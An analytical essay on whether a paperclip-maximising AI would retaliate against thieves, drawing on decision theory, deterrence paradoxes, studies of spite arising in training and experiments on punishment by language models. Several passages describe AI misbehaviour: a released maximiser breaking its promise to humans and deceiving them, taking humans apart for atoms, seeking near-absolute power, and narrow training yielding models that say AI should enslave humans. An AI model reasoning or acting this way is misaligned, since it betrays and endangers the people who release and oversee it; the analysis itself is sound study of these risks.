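Under these assumptions every opponent enters and the chain-store paradox returns. Applied to thieves, the proof starts with the last thief that the tough AI has committed itself to punish. That thief must be staying away, because otherwise the AI would have left it out of the plan. A weak AI would copy the tough one up to this point and then not punish the theft, since no later thief faces punishment. The thief has therefore learned nothing about which type it faces. It still thinks the AI is probably weak, so it steals,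 which contradicts the claim that it stays away. The plan therefore can't include a last punishment, which means it can't include any punishments.

The two results differ because the signal helps to tell the types apart in Maggi's model but not in Adolph and Wolfstetter's, where the weak agent can announce the tough one's plan without losing anything. A revenge term is more like Maggi's case if an inspection can distinguish a real change of goal from a mere announcement. Adolph and Wolfstetter also exclude random commitments, but acknowledge that allowing them might bring back equilibria in which commitment has value.

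### Spite that training produces

An AI might also come to value revenge without choosing to. Developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well, and the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways this could produce spite.

In the first, spite works as a commitment device. If an AI trains alongside other agents that can tell it is vengeful, they may give way to it, and training will then reinforce the vengefulness because it led to a higher score. This is Omohundro's mechanism, except that the training process changes the AI's goals instead of the AI changing them itself. It also depends on other agents being able to see the vengefulness. Macé and colleagues cite models by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in which evolution doesn't favour a concern with other agents' payoffs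 if nobody can see that concern.

Spite can also directly improve an agent's score relative to a rival's. Suppose a training run keeps whichever of two agents makes more paperclips, and one is on track to make 100 and its rival 110. If the first gives up 10 to destroy 30 of the rival's, it wins by 90 to 80. This works even if the rival isn't afraid of it or never learns what happened. Training that instead rewarded each agent for the number of paperclips it made would discourage the same act, because it leaves the first agent with 10 fewer.

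An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. Spite may also come from some other failure of generalisation, in which a system behaves acceptably in training but applies the wrong lesson elsewhere.

Training may also fail to correct punishments that are far too harsh. Suppose two AIs learn to keep the peace through a grim trigger strategy, in which one raid leads to raids forever. As long as neither raids, neither carries out the threat, so its harshness never lowers their scores and training doesn't soften it. After deployment, a single accident could start the endless raids. Macé and colleagues add that training may produce a simple desire to hurt wrongdoers more easily than a policy of working out which punishments are useful.

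Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their own results instead of by how they rank against others, removing vengeful examples from the data that AIs imitate, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can penalise it. But they still want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and it may be hard to tell from the outside whether an AI is punishing to deter or because it wants its target to suffer. A less spiteful AI might also get worse deals from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences.

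Selection can continue after training ends. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers and users may discard systems that perform badly once deployed, and that this selection could matter more in future. If vengeful systems got better deals for their owners, the owners might keep them.

### Tests on language models

Later experiments are relevant to some of these routes. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four language models that could pay to punish an unequal division. The models punished more often than people did, with odds about 12 times the human odds for OpenAI's o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished less as punishing became more expensive, while the models were generally less sensitive to the price. The models also reacted sharply to a split of 16 to 14, but hardly more strongly to a split of 20 to 10. If they learned to punish unequal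 splits from people, they exaggerated the human tendency.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a reason not to call every such punishment revenge. It had models play a game in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a common pool and can then pay to punish others. Many of the models punished the most generous contributors. People sometimes do this too, and it can be retaliation for earlier punishment, but the models did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The largest model mentioned, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead.

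Evidence on competition is less direct. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models under competitive pressure in a debate exaggerated their contributions, attacked their peers and used inflammatory language. The pressure came from the debate's set-up, not from training, so the experiment doesn't show that competitive training would give a model a lasting goal of harming its rivals.

The evidence for failures of generalisation is stronger. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in up to half of cases for some models. The work appeared in *Nature*. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the post by Macé and colleagues, lists it among the 2026 papers in *CLR's Research*. It shows that narrow training can produce broad malice, but not that it can produce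 a desire for revenge specifically. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now prioritises studying how traits such as spitefulness and punitiveness arise and how to steer them.

None of these experiments tests whether training makes a model spiteful because spite deters its opponents. A test would require comparing models trained among opponents that can detect spite with models trained among opponents that can't.

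### Human vengefulness

Natural selection may have added a revenge term to human goals. Like McCullough and colleagues, *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* traces revenge to its value as a deterrent. People take revenge because they expect it to feel good, much as a baby likes sugar water without knowing that calories helped its ancestors survive. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the tendency is at least five to seven million years old.

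According to the article, this is why people believe threats of nuclear retaliation. A country that has already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying its attacker, but its enemies expect its leaders to want revenge. Similarly, a few soldiers stationed in an allied country can't stop an invasion, but their deaths would make their own country angry enough to fight. But the method didn't appear to help President Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry enough to use nuclear weapons.

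People's revenge is poorly suited to deterrence in other ways. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people often say they took revenge to deter, but may come up with this explanation afterwards. People base the severity of a punishment more on how bad the offence was than on whether the punishment will prevent another. In economic games, they also punish partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others, and some studies cited in the article on nuclear deterrence found that most people felt worse after retaliating.

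These findings are compatible with the desire for revenge having evolved as a deterrent. A desire that disappeared whenever revenge was useless would not make a threat credible in a final encounter. But credibility doesn't explain why people match the severity of their revenge to the past offence. Macé and colleagues suggest that either the desire has generalised badly or it evolved partly for other reasons.

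An AI that added a revenge term to its own goals could choose the severity more carefully, but it could not avoid all useless punishments. Limiting the term to thefts that other agents would hear about would prevent some of them, but thieves who had read the term would then steal in secret.

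## Punishing because of a policy chosen in advance

An AI with a revenge term punishes a thief because it has come to want revenge. It is less obvious whether an AI that still wanted only paperclips could have a reason to punish when doing so would prevent no future theft. Suppose a thief steals once and will never return, and nobody else will ever hear about it. Some decision theorists think the AI should punish the thief anyway, because the thief would have been less likely to steal if it had expected punishment.

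### Judging the act or the policy

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each act by its effects, so the AI would again leave a single theft unpunished. Topper (2020) calls causal decision theory the current standard in decision theory and computer science in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should instead ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators computing the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would show it. Similarly, a thief that has correctly worked out how the AI decides has already gone through the AI's reasoning. If that reasoning led to punishment, the thief would probably have foreseen it and stayed away.

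In updateless decision theory, a closely related idea, an agent chooses a policy (a plan for every situation it might face) and sticks to it after learning which situation it is in. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the problem this is meant to solve. An agent that decides afresh each time can fail to make a choice that is bad in itself but part of the best policy.

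The philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker illustrates the disagreement. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. A causal agent would gain nothing by paying once it had reached the city. It knows this, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there. If the driver misjudges each kind of agent 1% of the time, agents that would pay lose $10,990 on average and agents that wouldn't pay lose $990,000.

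Causal decision theorists usually reply to such puzzles that the predictor is rewarding irrational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, so any agent can do well by predictably making the right choice.

Before meeting the driver, a causal agent would want to bind itself to pay, much as the AI might add a revenge term to its goal before any thief arrives. A functional agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it already acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. The difference also matters if someone predicts the agent's behavior from its original code, as a blackmailer does in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A causal agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse the blackmailer's demands, because the rewrite can't affect what the original code would do. A thief with an old copy of the AI's code would pose the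 same problem.

### One thief and one prediction

Suppose the AI must either always punish theft or never punish it. As before, a theft loses it 1,000 paperclips and punishing the thief another 3,000. The example makes five assumptions:

1. One thief has one opportunity to steal, and nobody else learns what happens.
2. The thief predicts the AI's response before deciding. It steals if it predicts no punishment and stays away if it predicts punishment.
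3. The prediction depends on the AI's actual policy and is right 90% of the time, whichever policy the AI has.
4. The thief acts on its prediction without allowing for error, and it has not committed itself to stealing regardless.
5. The AI always follows its policy and never blames the wrong agent.

If the AI always punishes, the thief wrongly expects no punishment 10% of the time, and steals. The AI then loses 4,000 paperclips, so its expected loss is 400. If it never punishes, the thief correctly predicts this 90% of the time, and steals. The AI then loses 1,000 paperclips, so its expected loss is 900. Always punishing therefore saves 500 paperclips on average, even though no punishment prevents a later theft.

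| Accuracy of the prediction | Expected loss if the AI always punishes | Expected loss if it never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 400 | 900 |
| 80% | 800 | 800 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 700 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 500 |

The policy stops paying at 80%. In general, always punishing is better if the accuracy is above

(L + C) / (2L + C)

where L is the loss from the theft and C is the loss from punishing. If punishing used up only 500 paperclips, an accuracy above 60% would be enough.

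The thief might also make one kind of mistake more often than the other, for example by recognising a punisher 90% of the time but mistaking half of all non-punishers for punishers. An AI that never punishes then loses only 500 paperclips on average, so always punishing would save it just 100. An AI gains less from being a punisher when thieves more often mistake non-punishers for punishers.

The third assumption is the most important. If 90% of owners never punish, a thief could be right 90% of the time by assuming that nobody does. But that thief would steal from this AI whatever the AI's policy was, so the AI would lose 4,000 paperclips if it always punished and 1,000 if it never did. The AI has a reason to punish only if the thief would have noticed its policy of punishing. A thief that can read the AI's code might notice, but one that has only heard that maximisers don't bother with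 revenge would not.

### Prediction before the crime, punishment after it

According to this argument, punishment deters because it is predictable. Suppose a president announced that refusing to pay taxes was no longer a crime. Past tax evaders would still have gone to prison, but their punishment would immediately stop deterring anyone. People are deterred when they expect the state to punish them even at a loss, and even though the threat failed to stop them. That expectation can be correct only if the state punishes the people it failed to deter.

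A causal agent can accept most of this, and may punish for the sake of its reputation. It still has no reason to punish a thief when nobody will hear of it. The tax example therefore supports the claim that deterrence works through prediction, but it doesn't settle whether to punish a single secret theft.

*The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* considers a case where the punishment also comes before the crime. A company called MegaTech lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. On Mondays it predicts which of them would steal and fires them. An employee who still has a job on Friday can steal without fear, because any firing would already have happened. The policy therefore fails to deter employees who obey rules only to avoid punishment, so the company predicts that they would steal and fires them along with the determined thieves. They can keep their jobs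 only by coming to prefer honesty or by making themselves unable to steal.

Adding a weak threat of later punishment helps little. If MegaTech catches 80% of would-be thieves on Monday and 10% of the rest after they steal, it punishes 82% of the employees who would risk a 10% chance of punishment. If it swaps the two percentages, it still punishes 82% of would-be thieves, but that group now includes only employees who would risk an 80% chance of punishment.

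An AI that attacked agents it expected to steal would have the same difficulty. It might stop some thefts by disabling the thieves, but any thief it spared would then have no attack to fear. Retaliation after a theft can deter even a thief that follows causal decision theory, because stealing would cause the punishment, so only the punisher has to consider more than what its act will cause.

The AI is in much the same position as the employee on Friday. By the time it decides whether to punish, the thief has already predicted its decision and acted on the prediction. A causal AI therefore sees no reason to punish, just as the employee sees no reason not to steal.

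### Kavka's paradoxes and Gauthier's answer

Philosophers discussed the same problem about nuclear attacks during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people.

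Kavka draws three paradoxes from this case. First, it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. Second, a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Third, it can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself so that it becomes willing to retaliate. Kavka compares relying on this corrupted future self to handing control to someone eager to punish or to a machine that retaliates automatically, which would also make the threat believable.

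Kavka is mainly concerned with morality. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, distinguishes the moral paradox from a parallel one about rationality, in which forming an intention serves an agent's ends but carrying it out does not. A paperclip maximiser faces the second paradox.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) as follows. An agent can't rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational because it will probably prevent an attack. So retaliating must be rational too, even if it does no good once an attack has happened.

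Lewis replies that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so it can be right to form the intention even if it is wrong to act on it. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause the agent to retaliate later.

MacIntosh also discusses Mark Vorobej's objection that even if agents should act on whichever disposition is best to have, the best disposition changes once the attack has happened. A disposition to retaliate might prevent an attack, but after the attack it can only do harm, so the agent should drop it. MacIntosh finds this compelling and concludes that the agent should change its preferences instead, as the AI with the revenge term did.

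In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier largely gave up his earlier position and asked instead whether carrying out a commitment leaves an agent better off than if it had never made one. A farmer's promise to help his neighbour in return for help with his own harvest passes this test, because he is better off getting help and returning it than doing neither. A single threat usually fails, because an agent only has to carry out a threat that hasn't worked. If a thief ignores the AI's threat and the AI carries it out, the AI loses 4,000 paperclips, whereas without the threat it would have lost at most 1,000.

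A policy of making threats can pass the test even when a single threat doesn't. Suppose ten separate thieves each predict the AI's response with 90% accuracy. If one steals and the AI punishes that thief, the AI loses 4,000 paperclips in total. If it never punished anyone, it would expect nine thefts and a loss of 9,000. But if three thieves stole, punishing them all would bring the loss to 12,000, so the AI couldn't justify the third punishment. For the same reason, Gauthier thinks a rational agent can't sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one so disastrous that carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

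Gauthier and the updateless theorist therefore disagree about the one-shot case. When a threat fails, the agent learns that making it turned out to be a mistake, and Gauthier thinks a rational agent must take this into account. An updateless agent ignores it, because a policy of punishing except when the threat has failed would mean never punishing, and thieves could predict that.

The dispute matters less to the AI's designer. If thieves haven't yet predicted what the AI will do, building one that will punish theft causes them to expect punishment. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore build one if the thieves' predictions were accurate enough. The theorists still disagree about whether the finished AI makes a mistake when it punishes.

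### Thieves that ignore punishment

So far the thief has only responded to its prediction of what the AI will do. But if the AI can benefit from a policy that thieves predict, a thief might benefit from a policy that the AI predicts, such as stealing whether or not the AI will punish it. An AI that predicted this might decide that punishing such a thief would be pointless.

Suppose one thief in ten has committed itself in this way, and the AI can tell which ones have. The rest still predict the AI's response with 90% accuracy.

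| The AI's policy | Expected loss per thief |
|---|---|
| Never punish | 910 |
| Always punish | 760 |
| Punish only thieves that have not committed themselves | 460 |
| The same, if every thief then commits itself | 1,000 |

Exempting committed thieves from punishment is the best policy if it doesn't encourage others to join them, and the worst if all the others do. An AI that expects thieves to take advantage of the exemption should punish every thief if fewer than one in seven would steal regardless, and never punish if the share is higher.

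The AI can more safely exempt thieves that never chose to be undeterrable, such as faulty machines, because punishing one would not deter others with the same fault. One defence of excusing insane offenders from ordinary punishment uses similar reasoning. The exemption works only if other thieves can't convincingly fake the fault.

Committing to steal no matter what is also risky for the thief. With the earlier figures of 1,000 gained from a theft and 2,500 lost to a punishment, it is worthwhile only if the AI backs down more than 60% of the time. If both sides commit, the thief steals and the AI punishes it. The AI loses 4,000 paperclips and the thief ends up 1,500 worse off, which is the worst outcome for both.

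Functional decision theory doesn't clearly determine whether the AI or the thief should give way. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of the theory that agents who follow it resist extortion, since giving in to threats encourages others to make them. But a thief that reasons this way might also defy an AI that threatens to punish it. To deter such a thief, the AI would have to be willing to punish it even when certain that the threat would have no effect. Gauthier similarly suggests that it may be rational to resist threats as a policy, so that threats work only on agents who are not fully rational.

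### Extortion and protection

An agent might try to resist extortion while respecting threats that protect property. The AI could protect its property by threatening, "Leave my wire alone or I will destroy your goods," or extort another agent by threatening, "Give me your wire or I will destroy your goods." In both cases the AI threatens to harm another agent, at a loss to itself, to change what that agent does. Gauthier's account of threats covers both, because he sets aside whether the threatened act would be immoral or illegal.

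One possible way to distinguish the threats is to compare how the target fares after giving in with how it would fare if the agent making the threat did not exist. A thief that gives in to the first threat is no worse off than if the AI and its wire had never existed. The target of the second threat is worse off if it gives in, because without the threatener it would still have its wire. If every agent gave in to the first kind of threat and defied the second, extortion would rarely work, and owners could protect their property without carrying out many punishments.

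This distinction requires the two sides to agree on what belongs to whom. In the jungle economy, agents hold things but don't own them. If the AI made its wire from ore that the thief would otherwise have reached, the thief is worse off because the AI exists. The thief might then see the AI's threat as extortion, while the AI might sincerely see it as protection. In that case, both would refuse to give way.

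*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a related difficulty for an AI that wants to change its goal so that it would never give in to blackmail. Blackmail is hard to define, and a carelessly written rule could also stop the AI from bribing some of its enemies to become allies, which it might still want to do. A thief that wanted to defy extortionists but avoid fights with owners would need to define extortion just as carefully.

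### Why these theories don't protect the weak

Functional agents can cooperate with copies of themselves and keep promises that a causal agent would break, but a functional agent with no goal except paperclips cooperates only when this leads to more paperclips. It has no reason to cooperate with an agent that will cooperate regardless, unless other agents would treat it differently because of that choice.

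Suppose humans are deciding whether to release a powerful paperclip maximiser that promises to leave them half the universe. They can't fully understand its code, but they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, so they release it. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise and can turn twice as much of the universe into paperclips if it breaks it. The AI would have a reason to keep its word only if the humans could tell whether this particular AI was going to, and would refuse to release it otherwise. Even then, it would have a stronger reason to deceive them if it could.

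The AI might still spare the humans if other powerful agents would give it something in return, or would refuse to trade with it unless it did. But those agents would have to offer more paperclips than the AI could make from what it would otherwise take.

The same reasoning applies to theft. A functional AI has no reason to leave a weak owner's wire alone if the owner can neither punish it nor offer it anything in return. An owner that can punish a thief a little may even be less safe from a functional AI than from a causal one, because the functional AI might defy a threat that would deter the causal one.

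## Where the argument fails for an agent that only counts paperclips

A paperclip maximiser could retaliate against thieves even though it places no value on punishing them, just as it oils its machines without valuing oil. In the first worked example, retaliation used up 3,000 paperclips and prevented the loss of 6,000. If the AI had no better option, its interest in paperclips would itself have been a reason to retaliate.

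Having a single goal implies the weaker claim that the AI will punish a thief only if it expects punishment to lead to more paperclips than anything else it could do.

The usefulness of deterrence doesn't show that this condition holds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow doesn't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, almost any owner would benefit from a reputation for punishing thieves, but the reputation may not be worth what it takes to build, and for an agent that only counts paperclips it often won't be.

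### Four thefts

Suppose four thieves steal from the AI. One takes 1,000 finished paperclips and keeps them in a warehouse. The other three each take enough wire for the AI to make 1,000 paperclips. Of these three, a staple-maker turns the wire into staples, a wasteful paperclip-maker makes 950 paperclips, and an efficient one makes 1,100.

| Theft | Change in paperclips that exist | Change in paperclips the AI holds |
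|---|---|---|
| Finished paperclips, which the thief keeps | 0 | −1,000 |
| Wire, which becomes staples | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wire, which becomes 950 paperclips | −50 | −1,000 |
| Wire, which becomes 1,100 paperclips | +100 | −1,000 |

The AI's goal is for paperclips to exist, so only the middle column matters to it. Only the staple-maker's theft does much harm. If all twenty observers were wasteful paperclip-makers, cutting each one's chance of stealing from 0.4 to 0.1 would still prevent six thefts but save only 300 paperclips, a tenth of what retaliation uses up. If they were all efficient paperclip-makers, deterring them would reduce the number of paperclips, and the AI would do better to give them the wire or copy their methods.

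The loss from the first theft is zero only if the thief keeps the paperclips intact for as long as the AI would have. In Yudkowsky's version of the goal, the AI counts how long each paperclip lasts, so it would lose half the paperclips' value if the thief melted them down halfway through that time. An AI that counted only the paperclips in existence on some final date might lose very little even then, because it could recover the metal and make them again.

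The efficient paperclip-maker adds 1,100 paperclips only if it would not have made them without the theft. If it would otherwise have bought wire that now goes to a nail factory, the theft leaves the world with 1,000 fewer paperclips.

### Whose paperclips count

Philosophers call a goal such as "that paperclips exist" agent-neutral and a goal such as "that I hold paperclips" agent-relative, though they usually apply these terms to reasons and moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Thomas Nagel's test, under which a reason is agent-relative if its general form refers back to the person who has it and agent-neutral if it doesn't. If I should phone a friend because the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and phoning a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do just as well. If I should phone because the call would make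 *my* friend happy, the reason is agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, described a theory as agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

Two copies of the same program can be partners if both want paperclips to exist, because they want the same thing. But if each wants to hold paperclips itself, their goals conflict even though their code is the same, since a paperclip in one copy's store is not in the other's.

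An agent that wants to hold paperclips itself loses 1,000 in each of the four thefts, so it has as much reason to deter the efficient paperclip-maker as the staple-maker. Most human owners are more like this agent. A company that lost its stock to a competitor would take no comfort in the competitor's higher output.

An agent-neutral AI also has to consider what deterred thieves do instead. Suppose retaliation prevents six thefts by staple-makers, but three of the thieves rob another paperclip factory instead. Retaliation then saves only 3,000 paperclips overall, the same number the AI used up to retaliate, so the AI gains nothing. An AI that wanted to hold paperclips itself would ignore the other factory's losses and count the full 6,000.

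Counting everyone's paperclips can also strengthen the case for retaliation. If punishing a thief uses up 3,000 paperclips, saves the AI 2,000 and saves a neighbouring paperclip factory another 2,000, the agent-neutral AI gains 1,000 because it counts both savings. An AI that wanted to hold the paperclips itself would lose 1,000 by punishing the thief, so it would leave the punishment to its neighbour.

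The potential thieves may also include both staple-makers and paperclip-makers. If ten of the twenty observers make staples and the other ten make paperclips efficiently, the same retaliation prevents three thefts by each group. It saves 3,000 paperclips that would have become staples but prevents the paperclip-makers from adding 300, so the net saving is only 2,700 and retaliation isn't worthwhile. The AI should at least make it clear that it won't retaliate against paperclip-makers.

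### A thief that wants the same thing

Suppose the thief also wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. The AI can then hurt the thief only by reducing the number of paperclips, which hurts the AI equally. It therefore can't destroy anything that matters more to the thief than to the AI.

The AI also has little to punish. The thief takes the wire only because it expects to make more paperclips from it than the AI would. If it is right, the theft serves the AI's goal. If the AI would make 1,000 paperclips and the thief expects to make 1,100 but would really make 950, the theft leaves 50 fewer paperclips, which is a loss for both, and the AI can show the thief the figures. Neither gains by misleading the other about how many paperclips the wire would make, so if each knows what the other wants, each can believe what the other says.

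If the thief still trusted its own estimate, a threat could deter it. It would give up an expected gain of 100 paperclips if it believed the AI would respond by destroying 200. But the AI would lose 200 paperclips by carrying out the threat. Each mistaken theft loses only 50, so the punishment would have to prevent more than four later thefts to be worthwhile. Arguing about the evidence would probably use up far fewer paperclips.

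LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. By the same reasoning, an inefficient paperclip-maker might give a more efficient one its wire, its machines and finally itself. The wiki treats such self-sacrifice as a rare exception to the rule that AIs try to survive.

More generally, agents that want the same thing don't need to fight over power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so they all have complete power over the pizza at once. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power at least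 partly reduces another's.

The AI could not safely assume that its own copies share its goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AIs to cooperate with people, considers both that an AI might care as much about $5 going to another instance of the same model as about $5 for itself, and that it might not care about the other instance's money at all. In the first case, instances would have no reason to punish one another for moving resources around, but in the second they could rob one another like strangers.

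A thief that wants to hold paperclips itself is much easier to punish. The AI can move the thief's paperclips to its own warehouse, using only energy and machine time to do this. The thief then loses everything it cares about, while the number of paperclips in the world stays the same.

### Punishment with no value of its own

People who think thieves deserve to suffer can count the suffering itself as a benefit. Suppose an owner would give up 1,500 paperclips just to see a thief punished. If retaliation uses up 3,000 paperclips and prevents the loss of 2,000, this owner will retaliate, because it values the punishment more than the net loss of 1,000. A paperclip maximiser whose goal doesn't include revenge would get nothing in return for those 1,000 paperclips, so it would not retaliate.

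Other values, such as fairness, can also restrain an owner, who might refuse to punish on doubtful evidence even when punishment would deter thieves. A paperclip maximiser would care about punishing the wrong agent only because doing so wastes resources, weakens deterrence or invites retaliation.

### Nobody left to deter

If punishing a thief uses up 3,000 paperclips and each theft loses the AI 1,000, the punishment has to prevent more than three later thefts to leave the AI with more paperclips. An AI that expects at most three more thefts therefore has no reason to punish, no matter how much the punishment would frighten potential thieves.

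An AI far stronger than everyone around it would have no use for a reputation for retaliating. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and an AI with anything close to this could stop a theft whenever it liked.

An AI that is still trying to become dominant might well attack a thief, but it would do so because the thief was in its way, and it would have the same reason to attack a rival that had never stolen anything. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-value maximisers, and that they might take large risks to get it if they would otherwise have very little influence. But Tarsney thinks we can infer much less from the usefulness of power about how AIs would behave in a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope to dominate. Retaliation is most likely to be worthwhile in such a world, so predicting it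 there requires details about the particular agents.

An AI about to shut down for good also has little reason to deter thieves. It would still care what happened to its paperclips afterwards, but its reputation won't protect them once it can no longer punish anyone. If another AI running the same program will take over the factory, though, thieves might reasonably expect the successor to behave as its predecessor did. The first AI could then have a reason to punish a thief even in its final hour, to protect the paperclips it leaves behind, whereas an AI that cared only about its own holdings would not.

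Even when nobody is left to deter, an agent's goal doesn't completely determine what it will do. Gallow gives an example in which an agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. The agent will have a chance to hand over one paperclip. A predictor that is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. Before making this choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

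Suppose the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction. If it reconsiders at each step, it knows that it would see no point in handing over the paperclip once it learned the prediction. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and ends up with 9. An agent that chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it hands over only one paperclip and ends up with 99. The two agents have the same goal but make decisions in different ways, and that difference could lead one paperclip maximiser to punish a last thief and another to let the thief go.

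### Better ways to get paperclips

Retaliation would also have to produce more paperclips than anything else the AI could do. The Arbital entry on getting more paperclips warns against stopping at the first policy that would produce some. For example, people often suggest that a paperclip maximiser would keep humans as trading partners, since even a much less productive partner can be worth trading with. Taking the humans apart and using their atoms to build better paperclip-makers would produce more paperclips than trading with them. The AI will keep searching until it finds this more productive policy, because it has no reason to settle for one that people find sensible.

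The entry compares the mistake to that of an employee asking for a pay rise. When the boss says the company would gain more by spending the money on computers, the employee starts finding fault with computers. The entry also gives the example of biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to make animals limit their own breeding for the sake of the environment. To avoid the mistake, it suggests imagining a machine that has no mind to persuade and outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips.

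People naturally suggest retaliation because many of them would retaliate. In the worked example, retaliation brought a net gain of 3,000 paperclips. But suppose the AI could instead seize the thief's whole factory. This would use up 8,000 paperclips and bring in machines and metal worth 15,000, for a net gain of 7,000 even if it deterred nobody.

The theft has almost nothing to do with the AI's decision to seize the factory, because it would have had the same reason to seize it from an honest neighbour. If the AI seizes whatever it can from everyone, its neighbours have no reason to leave its wire alone, because they will lose their factories either way. An AI strong enough to take everything would have to spare its honest neighbours to deter theft, and it would do so only if sparing them led to more paperclips than robbing them.

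Seizure looks much worse if the AI might fail. If it has only a 40% chance of success, and other thieves are deterred only when it succeeds, the expected benefit is 8,400 paperclips, or 40% of 21,000 (15,000 from the factory and 6,000 from prevented thefts). The net gain is only 400. Other agents might also unite against an AI that seized its neighbours' factories. Retaliation would then be the better choice, unless a lock or a trade yielded even more paperclips.

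Arbital's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that an AI will retaliate just because retaliation would yield some paperclips. But it doesn't show that retaliation is never the best option. Some policy has to be the best, and for an AI with scattered wire, strong neighbours and no practical locks, that policy might be retaliation.

### What counting evenly means for risk

If an agent values each additional paperclip as much as the one before, its goal is linear in paperclips and it is risk neutral about them. It would rather have a 1% chance of a million paperclips than 9,999 for certain.

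Forethought explains when an AI that counts only paperclips would be risk neutral about resources. It has to value every paperclip equally and choose whatever it thinks best serves its goal. It also has to know how many paperclips it can make from its resources, and that number has to rise in proportion to the resources. If it used the best ore first, so that each extra tonne yielded fewer paperclips, it would be risk averse about resources even though it valued every paperclip equally.

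Many agents get less out of each extra unit of resources as they gain more, which makes them risk averse. This can make retaliation more or less attractive. Suppose an owner has resources worth 50,000 paperclips and faces a 5% chance of a raid that would take 40,000. Punishing today's thief would use up 3,000 and would certainly prevent the raid. The expected saving is only 2,000, so an AI that values every paperclip equally would not retaliate. An owner that values every doubling of its resources equally would retaliate, much as people buy insurance against a fire.

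Now suppose the raid is certain to happen unless the owner deters it, and retaliation has a 10% chance of doing so. Retaliating saves an expected 4,000 paperclips and uses 3,000, so the linear AI retaliates. The more cautious owner doesn't, because the raid will most likely happen anyway, and it would rather be left with 10,000 paperclips than 7,000.

A linear AI doesn't give extra weight to disastrous losses. Losing 40,000 paperclips is exactly forty times as bad for it as losing 1,000, even if it has few others. It will therefore sometimes take long shots or ignore threats that would alarm a human owner.

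### Deterring a thief with one goal

The thief may also be an agent that maximises a single quantity, such as staples. To deter it, the victim has to threaten something that affects the number of staples. If the thief only wanted staples to exist, it would not mind the victim taking its staples and storing them safely, but it would mind the victim melting them down.

Even the threat of deactivation might not deter the thief. An agent-neutral staple-maker counts its own deactivation as a loss only insofar as it results in fewer staples. If an equally good machine would replace it at once, it loses almost nothing. To deter it, the threat would have to cover the factory as well as the program that runs it.

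A linear thief is hardest to deter when the possible prize is huge. Suppose it has a 1% chance of stealing a mine worth a billion staples, so an attempt gains it 10 million staples on average. If the victim punishes every failed attempt, each punishment has to take more than about 10.1 million staples from the thief to deter it. If the thief has only a million to lose, no punishment will be enough.

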